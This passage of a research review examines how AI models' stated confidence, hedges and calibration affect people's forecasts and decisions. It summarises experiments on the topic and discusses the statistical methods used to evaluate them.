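Schoenegger and colleagues expected AI to help weaker forecasters most, as others have claimed, but found no difference in how much it helped skilled and unskilled ones. The extra effect on skilled people was 0.004 for the good assistant and 0.001 for the overconfident one. But the standard error was 0.06, so the data are compatible with a difference of 0.12 in either direction, which is about half the assistants' whole effects of 0.21 and 0.25. The skill measure was also crude. It combined people's accuracy on three yes/no questions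 with their guesses about other participants' answers. One of the questions asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world within weeks. People who scored in the top half were not significantly more accurate on the main questions. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether skill matters.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4-Turbo is a weak forecaster by today's standards, so the best weight to give an assistant's forecast is probably higher now than it was in 2023. Few trials have tested people using newer models.

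Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot that did collect probabilities. In the main study, 78 people in teams of three each entered their own forecasts on live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had one of four language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the models alone averaged 0.055 and the market's odds scored 0.035.

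Ming grouped the 42 people who had AI by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than saying 50% every time. Another nine who went back and forth with the model and questioned it scored 0.038. The average for all 42 works out to about 0.136, which looks like a small benefit from AI but describes almost none of them.

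These figures warrant caution. Ming classified people after the fact, so the styles may reflect ability they already had. Teammates talked to each other, so there are far fewer than 42 independent observations, and anyone could have looked up Polymarket's odds. The scores are also strangely uniform. The 95% interval for the 35 people without AI, 0.144 to 0.150, implies a standard deviation of about 0.009, but luck on ten yes/no questions would normally produce several times as much spread. Ming acknowledges the low variance, and also dropped one participant for a negative Brier score, although Brier scores cannot be negative.

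If the pattern holds up in the preregistered replication Ming is preparing, it will affect what "user skill" means. General cognitive ability correlated with error at about −0.45 among people without AI, but at −0.10 among people with AI. For those with AI, the best predictor was a questionnaire measure of perspective-taking, at −0.32. Skill at forecasting alone may therefore differ from skill at using a forecaster. In a separate group whose model refused to give answers, the would-be copiers scored 0.149, the same as people without AI. This suggests that the copiers' advantage came from the model's numbers and not from thinking harder.

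*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for the influence of language models in real Metaculus forecasts and found no sign that users had picked up the models' errors. Metaculus users are experienced and care about calibration, so this may not hold for others, and randomly assigning AI help would give stronger evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Businesses have run larger trials on forecasts of quantities. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a field experiment on retail demand in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. None of these studies varied stated confidence by itself.

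### Randomised confidence and recorded priors

The most direct remedy is to show everyone the same answers and assign the stated confidence at random. In ordinary use, models and people both tend to be confident on easy questions, so a user may agree with a confident model because she already knew the answer. Suppose that her true weights are $b=0.4$ and $d=0.8$, and that her prior log-odds rise by 0.5 on average for each unit of the model's. A regression that leaves out her prior will estimate

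$$b+0.5\,d=0.4+0.5\times0.8=0.8$$

which is twice the real influence of the model's confidence. Random assignment breaks the link between confidence and prior, so the same regression then gives 0.4 on average.

Randomising the stated confidence identifies its average effect on these users' forecasts for these answers, provided that nothing else in the text changes with the confidence and readers find every version believable. If researchers draw a number at random for each answer, it carries no information about the truth, and readers who get feedback will learn to ignore it. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person to one of two consistent rules, such as always showing the model's calibrated figure or always showing an inflated version of it.

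Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, inflated confidence in this way without changing which answer the advice favoured. If the advice favours an answer with log-odds $A>0$, they display $\alpha A+\beta$, where $\alpha$ stretches the differences between high-confidence and low-confidence advice and $\beta$ raises the minimum (these are not the coefficients of the outcome regression). For the user who multiplies all stated log-odds by 0.386, $\alpha=2.59$ and $\beta=0$ would cancel her discounting. That setting turns a stated 70% into 90%, so the overconfident model in the two-model example is the calibrated one adjusted for her.

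Vodrahalli and colleagues report that inflating the AI's displayed confidence improved people's final predictions across four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph or detecting sarcasm. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. However, the researchers judged the final predictions by accuracy and confidence, and someone can gain on both while becoming worse calibrated. They also concede that inflated confidence can mislead users, and don't recommend displaying it in practice.

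They used the second remedy, asking for a response before showing the advice. Recorded priors identify $d$ and show how much of a good final forecast the user could have made alone. This approach assumes that asking for a prior doesn't change the final forecast, which a study can check by asking only on some questions. It also assumes that people report their priors precisely, but errors are large near the ends of the scale. Someone who means 99% and someone who means 99.99% may both type 100%, though their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. Errors in the recorded prior make $d$ look too small and can cause some of the prior's effect to be attributed to $b$. Randomly assigning confidence prevents this misattribution, so the two remedies work better together.

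The regression coefficient $b$ combines how often people change their answers with how far they move them. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' data, people left their answer unchanged between 44% and 65% of the time, depending on the task. A $b$ of 0.3 could describe someone who always gives the language model a weight of 0.3, or someone who ignores it half the time and otherwise gives it a weight of 0.6. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted separate statistical models for whether people changed their answer and by how much, which describes the data better when many forecasts don't change.

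### Several models, several kinds of user

Randomising confidence for one group of users shows what works for that group. To find out whether the result reflects the model rather than those particular users, researchers need to test several models with each of several groups, as in the table of two models and two users. If one model's users score best in every group, a general claim about the model is reasonable for people like those tested. If the order changes from group to group, the ranking depends on who will use the model.

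Researchers have to define the groups before anyone forecasts, using something like professional training or a test score. Ming's working styles don't meet this requirement. Crossing models with user groups also requires a large sample. In a balanced design with two models and two groups, the estimate of how much one model's advantage over the other differs between groups has twice the standard error of the estimate of the overall difference between the models, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many people.

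When people differ in ways that no grouping captures, the regression can give each person and each question its own terms. For person $i$ and question $j$,

$$L(r_{ij})=a+u_i+v_j+(b+b_i)\,L(c_{ij})+d\,L(p_{ij})+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $u_i$ is a person's general tendency to give high or low probabilities, $b_i$ is how far their trust in the language model departs from the average, and $v_j$ is a shift that everyone shares on a question, perhaps because of that morning's news. Estimating these effects separates the variation that comes from people from the variation that comes from questions. The method assumes that the effects add up on the log-odds scale and follow a known distribution, usually normal. Each person must also see the language model state several levels of confidence, because $b_i$ can't be estimated from the answers of someone who only ever sees "90%".

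*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a related method from educational testing, item response theory, which explains a pupil's marks by her ability and the difficulty of each question. The paper models the log-odds of success as a score for the user's behaviour minus a score for the task's difficulty, and tests the predictions on users it left out of the fit. Such a model separates user skill from task difficulty, but it doesn't measure the effect of stated confidence unless confidence is a separate term.

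Researchers can also recalibrate each user's forecasts afterwards, using her past results to estimate how often events happen when she gives a particular probability. In the two-model example, this changes the discounting user's 58% to 70%. Her Brier score is then 0.210 with either model, which correctly shows that both models gave her the same information. Recalibration identifies each user's own reliability term in Murphy's decomposition.

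The method assumes that her habits are stable, and it needs more data than most studies have. After ten forecasts at 70%, the share that came true has a standard error of about 14 points. A sensible compromise is to mix her own correction with the one for all users, giving hers more weight as her results accumulate. Researchers should also fit the correction on earlier questions and test it on later ones. But scores for the corrected forecasts can't replace the original scores, because the user still believes 58% and will act on that rather than on the analyst's figure.

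### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues compare two groups of forecasters and divide the difference in their Brier scores among bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate an event's probability. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise is variation that doesn't.

One of their examples makes the distinction concrete. Someone tosses a coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another sees the first toss and an unrelated one but thinks they are the two that count, so she says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Both average 25%, so neither is biased, and both forecasts have a covariance of 0.0625 with the outcome, so they contain equal information. But the second forecaster's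 variance is 0.1875, and the 0.125 in excess of the covariance is noise. On the probability scale,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\bar y(1-\bar y)+\text{bias}^2+\text{noise}-\text{information}$$

so the first forecaster expects a score of 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125 and the second expects 0.25. Noise alone doubles the error.

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which entangles bias with noise, so the full model works with hidden variables that have no limits. An event happens if $Z^*$, the sum of all the signals that bear on it, is positive. The forecaster's reading of the signals is $Z$, and both are normally distributed, with the variance of $Z^*$ set to 1. Then

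$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[Z]-\mathbb{E}[Z^*],\qquad \gamma=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*),\qquad \delta=\mathrm{Var}(Z)-\gamma$$

are bias, information and noise, and the forecast is $\Phi(Z/\sqrt{1-\gamma})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the effect of changing one component depends on the other two, Satopää and colleagues average its contribution over all six orders in which the three could change.

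The model's crucial assumption is that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and their forecasts would look the same as those of people who had less information. The model also assumes that forecasters within a group are interchangeable and that questions are independent and alike in base rate. In simulations, moderate violations of the normality and independence assumptions did little harm.

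Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Training in probability lowered individuals' Brier scores from 0.21 to 0.19, almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had intended it to reduce bias. Eliminating noise would have cut the comparison groups' error by about half, while eliminating bias or supplying complete information would each have cut it by about a quarter. The same analysis works for language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, training on the Brier score improved a model mainly by increasing the information in its forecasts, while the improvement from training on the log score came more from reduced noise.

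Combined with random assignment, the method could show how stated confidence affects readers. One group would read a language model's answers with calibrated confidence, another would read the same answers with inflated confidence, and the method would estimate whether the groups differed in bias, information or noise. However, Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, so readers who all gave an overconfident language model too much weight would appear noisy even though their error was systematic. Underconfident readers would tend to look less informed than they are, since noise can't be negative.

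The method also describes only group averages, so it would miss the two users whose opposite errors cancel at 70%. It needs many questions as well. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191, and a study with 120 questions would fall within that range, but one with six would not.

### When a model improves an existing forecast

How much weight a model's forecast deserves depends on what its user already knows. Research on hybrid forecasting, which combines human and machine predictions, predates language models. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a competition that tested whether people made better geopolitical forecasts when they could see statistical models' predictions. Schoenegger and colleagues note that one hybrid system from that competition outperformed people alone.

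Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied the question without human users. They took 4,974 resolved yes/no questions that each had an outside forecast $g$ from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model, and asked four open language models for their own forecasts $f$. The combined forecast is $g+\lambda(f-g)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the model. The Brier score is lowest at

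$$\lambda^*=-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}$$

This is positive if the model's forecast tends to be lower than the outside forecast when the outside forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. A model can therefore improve a forecast that is more accurate than its own. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, 25% worse than the outside forecasts' 0.076 after recalibration. But combining all the sources, with weights from earlier questions, improved the outside score by 3.35%. The improvement was about as large on 1,173 later questions, but its interval included zero.

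The best weight for the models' forecasts varied greatly with the outside source. Averaged over questions, their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions whose source had the fewest traders or forecasters, and 0.03 in the quarter whose source had the most. If a market's forecast is 70% and the models' is 55%, the combined forecast is 67% with the first weight and 69.6% with the second. By analogy, a novice and an expert who see the same calibrated model's forecasts should give them different weights, so different values of $b$ needn't mean different levels of skill. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast first, the models' own forecasts became more accurate, but what they could add to the outside forecast fell by half.

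Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence did not help in deciding when to prefer its forecast to an outside one. Confidence predicted whether the model's forecast would be closer to the outcome no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.463 and 0.501 for the four models. An estimate based on each model's record on earlier questions and signals such as its disagreement with the outside forecast reached an AUROC of 0.681. These were open models without web search, and stated confidence might be a better predictor in stronger systems.

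Part of the failure comes from the task. Suppose the market's forecast is 70%, the model's is 55%, and the true probability is 55%. The model's expected squared error is lower by 0.0225, but the market's forecast is closer whenever the event happens, which is 55% of the time. Even a perfect forecaster can therefore be further from the outcome in most individual comparisons, and no statement of confidence could predict well which forecast will be closer on such questions. A user with a forecast of her own needs to know whether the model has evidence that she lacks, whereas "I'm 90% sure" describes the model's chance of being right.

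## Whether better-calibrated confidence leads to better decisions

Developers who improve a model's stated confidence hope that people will follow the model when it is likely to be right and trust themselves when it isn't. Researchers can test this by changing the confidence people see while keeping the model's answers the same, then scoring what people choose. In most of these experiments, the displayed confidence changed how often people followed the model but seldom made their final answers much more accurate.

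### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age and occupation. A conventional predictive model also made a prediction for each person. After 20 practice rounds, each participant answered 40 questions alone and then chose between their own answer and the model's. A right final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one lost 2 cents. Half the participants also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated.

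Zhang and colleagues found that people who saw the model's confidence scores followed it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see the scores followed it about equally often at every confidence level. The researchers call this an improvement in trust calibration, but the two groups' final answers did not differ significantly in accuracy.

The participants had little to gain from seeing the model's confidence. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and on average the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level, even the lowest. If they had only the displayed confidence to guide them, they would have done best by always choosing the model's answer, so the available gain that Guo and colleagues call $\Delta$ was about zero. Seeing high confidence could still have led participants to follow the model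 more often, but they rarely disagreed with it on those questions.

The study was also small. Even if all the participants had been equally skilled, comparing two groups of 36 people on 40 questions each would reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more.

### Hedges in words

Language models more often express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

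| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 4.30 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 4.34 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.27 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 4.22 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy by 9 points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People's confidence in their own answers was almost the same in every group, although accuracy varied by 10 points.

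Kim and colleagues found one of the largest effects of stated confidence on people's answers, but better calibration didn't cause it. They chose at random which of the system's answers to hedge, so the hedges didn't indicate which ones were wrong. The hedges helped because they made people rely less on a system that was wrong half the time, and people without the system did best.

The results can still suggest where a hedge would be useful. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong was 43.6% without a hedge and 52.0% with one. On questions it got right, accuracy was 92.2% without a hedge and 89.2% with one. If a fraction $a$ of the hedged answers are right, hedging them changes people's accuracy by

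$$8.4\,(1-a)-3.0\,a$$

percentage points, which is positive when $a$ is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges the break-even point is about 57%. Both figures are rough, but they show why a model has to put its hedges on the right answers to help its users. A model that is right 90% of the time and hedges at random would make them less accurate.

People also respond to confidence phrases less gradually than a probability scale would suggest. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions that began with different phrases. They relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 92% for "I'm completely sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's", but only 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and on the same share that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular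 confidence. The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases could be chance. The rates also don't show whether relying on the answers helped people.

The effect of a warning also depends on how much of the answer it covers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect its errors. A statement of uncertainty about the whole answer didn't increase agreement, but it lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relations that an answer asserted made people less likely to click on links or search the web, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

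### Confidence that is too high or too low

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared well-calibrated AI confidence with overconfident and underconfident versions and measured how much the AI's advice improved people's accuracy. Underconfidence made people reject good advice, which reduced the improvement by an estimated 9.1 points in one experiment (95% interval 4.8 to 13.3) and 6.2 in another (2.3 to 10.1). These estimates assume that nothing else affected both how often people rejected the advice and how much their accuracy improved. The finding fits Vodrahalli and colleagues' evidence that inflating an adviser's confidence can help people who discount it.

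An AI's confidence also affects how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 5.88 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.63 when it was low. Ratings differed by only about 0.14 between correct and incorrect advice, so people's confidence varied more with the AI's certainty than with whether its advice was correct.

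An AI's confidence can influence people's self-confidence even after the advice ends. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's self-confidence moved persistently towards the AI's average confidence. Most participants were overconfident at the start, and their calibration became worse.

The newer paper tests whether the same influence can be useful. In a preregistered experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback, practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then judged 120 more images without help. Their chance of winning $4 depended on their Brier score in this last stage. Three groups practised with the same AI but saw different versions of its predictions. One group saw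 its original probabilities, which were underconfident because its developers had trained it on human judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and the third saw only its yes/no predictions.

Only the cautious, miscalibrated display improved people's own calibration. The group that saw it reduced its calibration error, measured by the reliability term in Murphy's formula, from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors barely changed. The share of images this group classified correctly rose by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the recalibrated display and 2.6 for the yes/no predictions, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

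People in the cautious group became better calibrated without making noticeably better yes/no judgements. In the paper's regression on log-odds, the actual log-odds before the practice stage averaged 0.29 times the stated ones, so a stated 95% meant about 70%. Afterwards the factor was 0.55, and a stated 95% meant about 83%. Someone who only has to judge whether a cell is more likely than not to be a blast would make the same choice in either case. But someone who should act only when the probability is above 80% would be right to act on a stated 95% only after the practice stage. The experiment didn't include such decisions, so this benefit is still a prediction.

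### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The researchers consider someone who decides whether to act using only the AI's confidence and her own, formed before seeing any advice. They call her policy monotone if an increase in either confidence never makes her less willing to act, and they argue that any rational person's policy is monotone. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone policy is worse than the best policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

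Suppose a doctor has to decide which of 200 patients to treat for pneumonia. A model given only the chest X-ray assigns each patient a 60% or 80% chance of having it. The doctor's own view of each patient is either "doubtful" or "fairly sure".

| Doctor's view | Model says 60% | Model says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 50 patients, 30 ill (60%) | 20 patients, 4 ill (20%) |
| Fairly sure | 50 patients, 30 ill (60%) | 80 patients, 76 ill (95%) |

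The model is calibrated, because 60 of the 100 patients with a model probability of 60% are ill, as are 80 of the 100 with a probability of 80%. The doctor's view is also informative, since 49% of the patients she is doubtful about are ill, compared with 82% of the others. But among the patients she is doubtful about, those with the higher model probability are less likely to be ill. This could happen if old lung scars mislead the model, while the doctor has seen the patients' records.

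Treating an ill patient gains 1 point, treating a healthy one loses 1, and not treating scores 0. The best policy treats everyone except the 20 patients in the top right cell and scores 10 + 10 + 72 = 92. To follow it, the doctor would have to treat her doubtful patients when the model says 60% and leave them untreated when it says 80%, which would seem absurd to her. If her policy is monotone, the best she can do is treat only the patients she is fairly sure about, which scores 82, compared with 80 for treating everyone.

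Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the event never becomes less likely when one of the two rises and the other rises or stays the same. The largest violation is the maximum alignment error:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\max_{h\le h',\;b\le b'}\bigl[\Pr(y=1\mid h,b)-\Pr(y=1\mid h',b')\bigr]$$

Here it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If it is zero, some monotone policy is optimal, and if it is small, some monotone policy is nearly optimal.

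One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The model would then show 20% for the 20 patients in the top right cell, 95% for the 80 below them and 60% for everyone else. A doctor who treats everyone above 50% would score the full 92 points. However, the model needs her view as an input before it can show these numbers, which then combine her information with its own. The Brier score of the displayed probabilities improves from 0.20 to 0.155. The extra 10 points come from combining the two sources of evidence for her, which better calibration of the model alone could not do.

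The theorem also represents everything the doctor knows as a single level of confidence. If she remembers that a scar caused her doubt, she can disregard the model's 80% for that patient and needs no alignment. Because the theorem proves only that such situations exist, experiments are needed to measure how much misalignment matters in practice.

### Experiments on alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in Vodrahalli and colleagues' data, using responses from 471 American participants who stated their confidence before and after seeing advice. The higher the adviser's confidence in an outcome, the more people moved towards it, whatever they had thought before. This supports the assumption that people follow monotone policies. With advice, people achieved a higher AUROC than the adviser alone on only one of the four tasks, recognising cities, which also had the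 best alignment.

The other tasks fit the theory less well. The maximum alignment error was 0.298 for predicting incomes and 0.058 for dating paintings. Yet people's AUROC after advice was only 0.001 below the adviser's for incomes, but 0.047 below for paintings. The tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recommend caution until someone varies alignment within a single task.

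*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence, which was calibrated by design, and could revise both responses. They gained a point for each correct final guess and lost one for each wrong guess, and each point was worth 12 pence. Of the 703 participants, about 400 formed four groups for comparison and 302 supplied data for realigning the AI.

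The researchers controlled alignment by biasing the 21 cards. In the least aligned group, the cards showed too little red when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence suggested, and too much when it was less red. The researchers measured whether the final guess matched the pile's majority colour, which is a better measure than points won because it doesn't depend on the luck of the draw. When their first guess was wrong, people in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the least aligned group.

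That comparison changes the participants' own evidence as well as the alignment. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with AI confidence that the researchers had recalibrated for each level of human confidence. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess had been right but weak, with odds of only 2.6 to 1, when it had been wrong. The 2-point estimate is the more relevant one because a developer can change a model's displayed confidence but not what its users already know.

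The theorem can't explain the 15-point difference either, because the best achievable results barely differed between the groups. Misaligned confidence may instead be harder to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies someone who makes a series of decisions and sees the outcome after each one. Suppose she distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and the AI uses 12. Without alignment, she may have to learn the best action separately for all 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence, and act whenever the AI's confidence is above the relevant cut-off.

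Regret is the total payoff she loses while learning. With $|H|$ levels of her own confidence and $|B|$ levels of the AI's, any learning method will in some situations have a regret of order

$$\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$$

whereas under perfect alignment a simple method keeps regret to order $\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$, however many levels the AI uses. These expressions describe how regret grows, so they can't say how many rounds a person would need. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran the method on data from the card game and from Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks, it still worked well with imperfect alignment. The learner in these tests was an algorithm, and chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right.

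### Why effects on decisions are small

The main experiments differ in whether the displayed confidence contained any information and in what they recorded about people's own beliefs.

| Experiment | Did confidence track accuracy? | Own belief recorded | Effect on accuracy or best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, incomes | Yes | Yes/no guess before advice | No significant difference |
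| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | No, hedges were random | Five-point rating of final answer | +9 points with first-person hedges |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, cards | Yes | Confidence before and after advice | About +2 points from realignment |
| *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, blood cells | Yes, but too cautious in one group | Probability | No clear difference between displays |

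Both medical experiments tested laypeople, so they can't show how doctors would respond. A specialist often has information that a model lacks, which could make the model's confidence more useful to her than it was to Zhang and colleagues' participants.

People may also pay little attention to stated confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about plant care, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Most also saw an indication of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. This difference is small but statistically significant, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.21 based on about 4,000 people. The researchers didn't ask participants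 for probabilities or choices.

Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason people in the experiment responded weakly to stated confidence. Some interviewees took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. The response may also have been weak because each person in the experiment saw only one level of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw several levels and responded much more strongly. If half of a study's participants ignore the confidence, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people to detect it.

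Even when people do change their forecasts, their payoffs may hardly change. Suppose the true probabilities of different events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a user's forecasts are all 10 points too high. She gains 1 point for acting when the event happens, loses 1 when it doesn't, and scores 0 for not acting. Her error changes her decision only when the true probability is between 40% and 50%, which is a tenth of all cases. In those cases she loses an average of 0.1 points by acting, so the error costs her

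$$0.1\times0.1=0.01$$

points per decision. In general the loss here is the square of the error, so halving a calibration error removes three-quarters of the loss but may still save very little.

Her Brier score also gets worse by 0.01, but payoffs vary much more by chance than Brier scores do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 between two groups, a study would need about 6,000 independent forecasts per group for Brier scores and almost 70,000 decisions per group for payoffs. When researchers know the true probabilities, as in the card game, they can avoid much of this noise by scoring each choice on its expected payoff.

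### What a null result shows

Suppose an experiment compares calibrated and overconfident displays, and the payoff difference is zero, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.03 points per decision. This rules out a large benefit for these people at these stakes. It doesn't show that their forecasts stayed the same, because removing a 10-percentage-point forecast error could raise the payoff by only 0.01 points. It also doesn't show that reader ECE or the calibration gap is a bad measure of what people believe.

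To interpret the result, researchers need the participants' own forecasts and the rational benchmark. If the benchmark is barely above the payoff from always following the model, as in Zhang and colleagues' task, the experiment is a weak test of calibration. If there was room to improve but people's forecasts didn't change, the display failed to inform them. If their forecasts improved but their choices didn't, they may have had trouble turning beliefs into actions, or the forecasts that improved may have been too far from the decision threshold to change a choice. Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so a null result for accuracy doesn't apply to a doctor who should treat a dangerous infection at a 10% chance.

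A positive result needs a similar check, because Kim and colleagues' hedges improved accuracy without carrying any information. A study could isolate the value of calibration by showing one group hedges on the model's least confident answers and another group the same number of hedges on randomly chosen answers. Any difference between the groups would then come from where the hedges were, not from a general loss of trust in the model.
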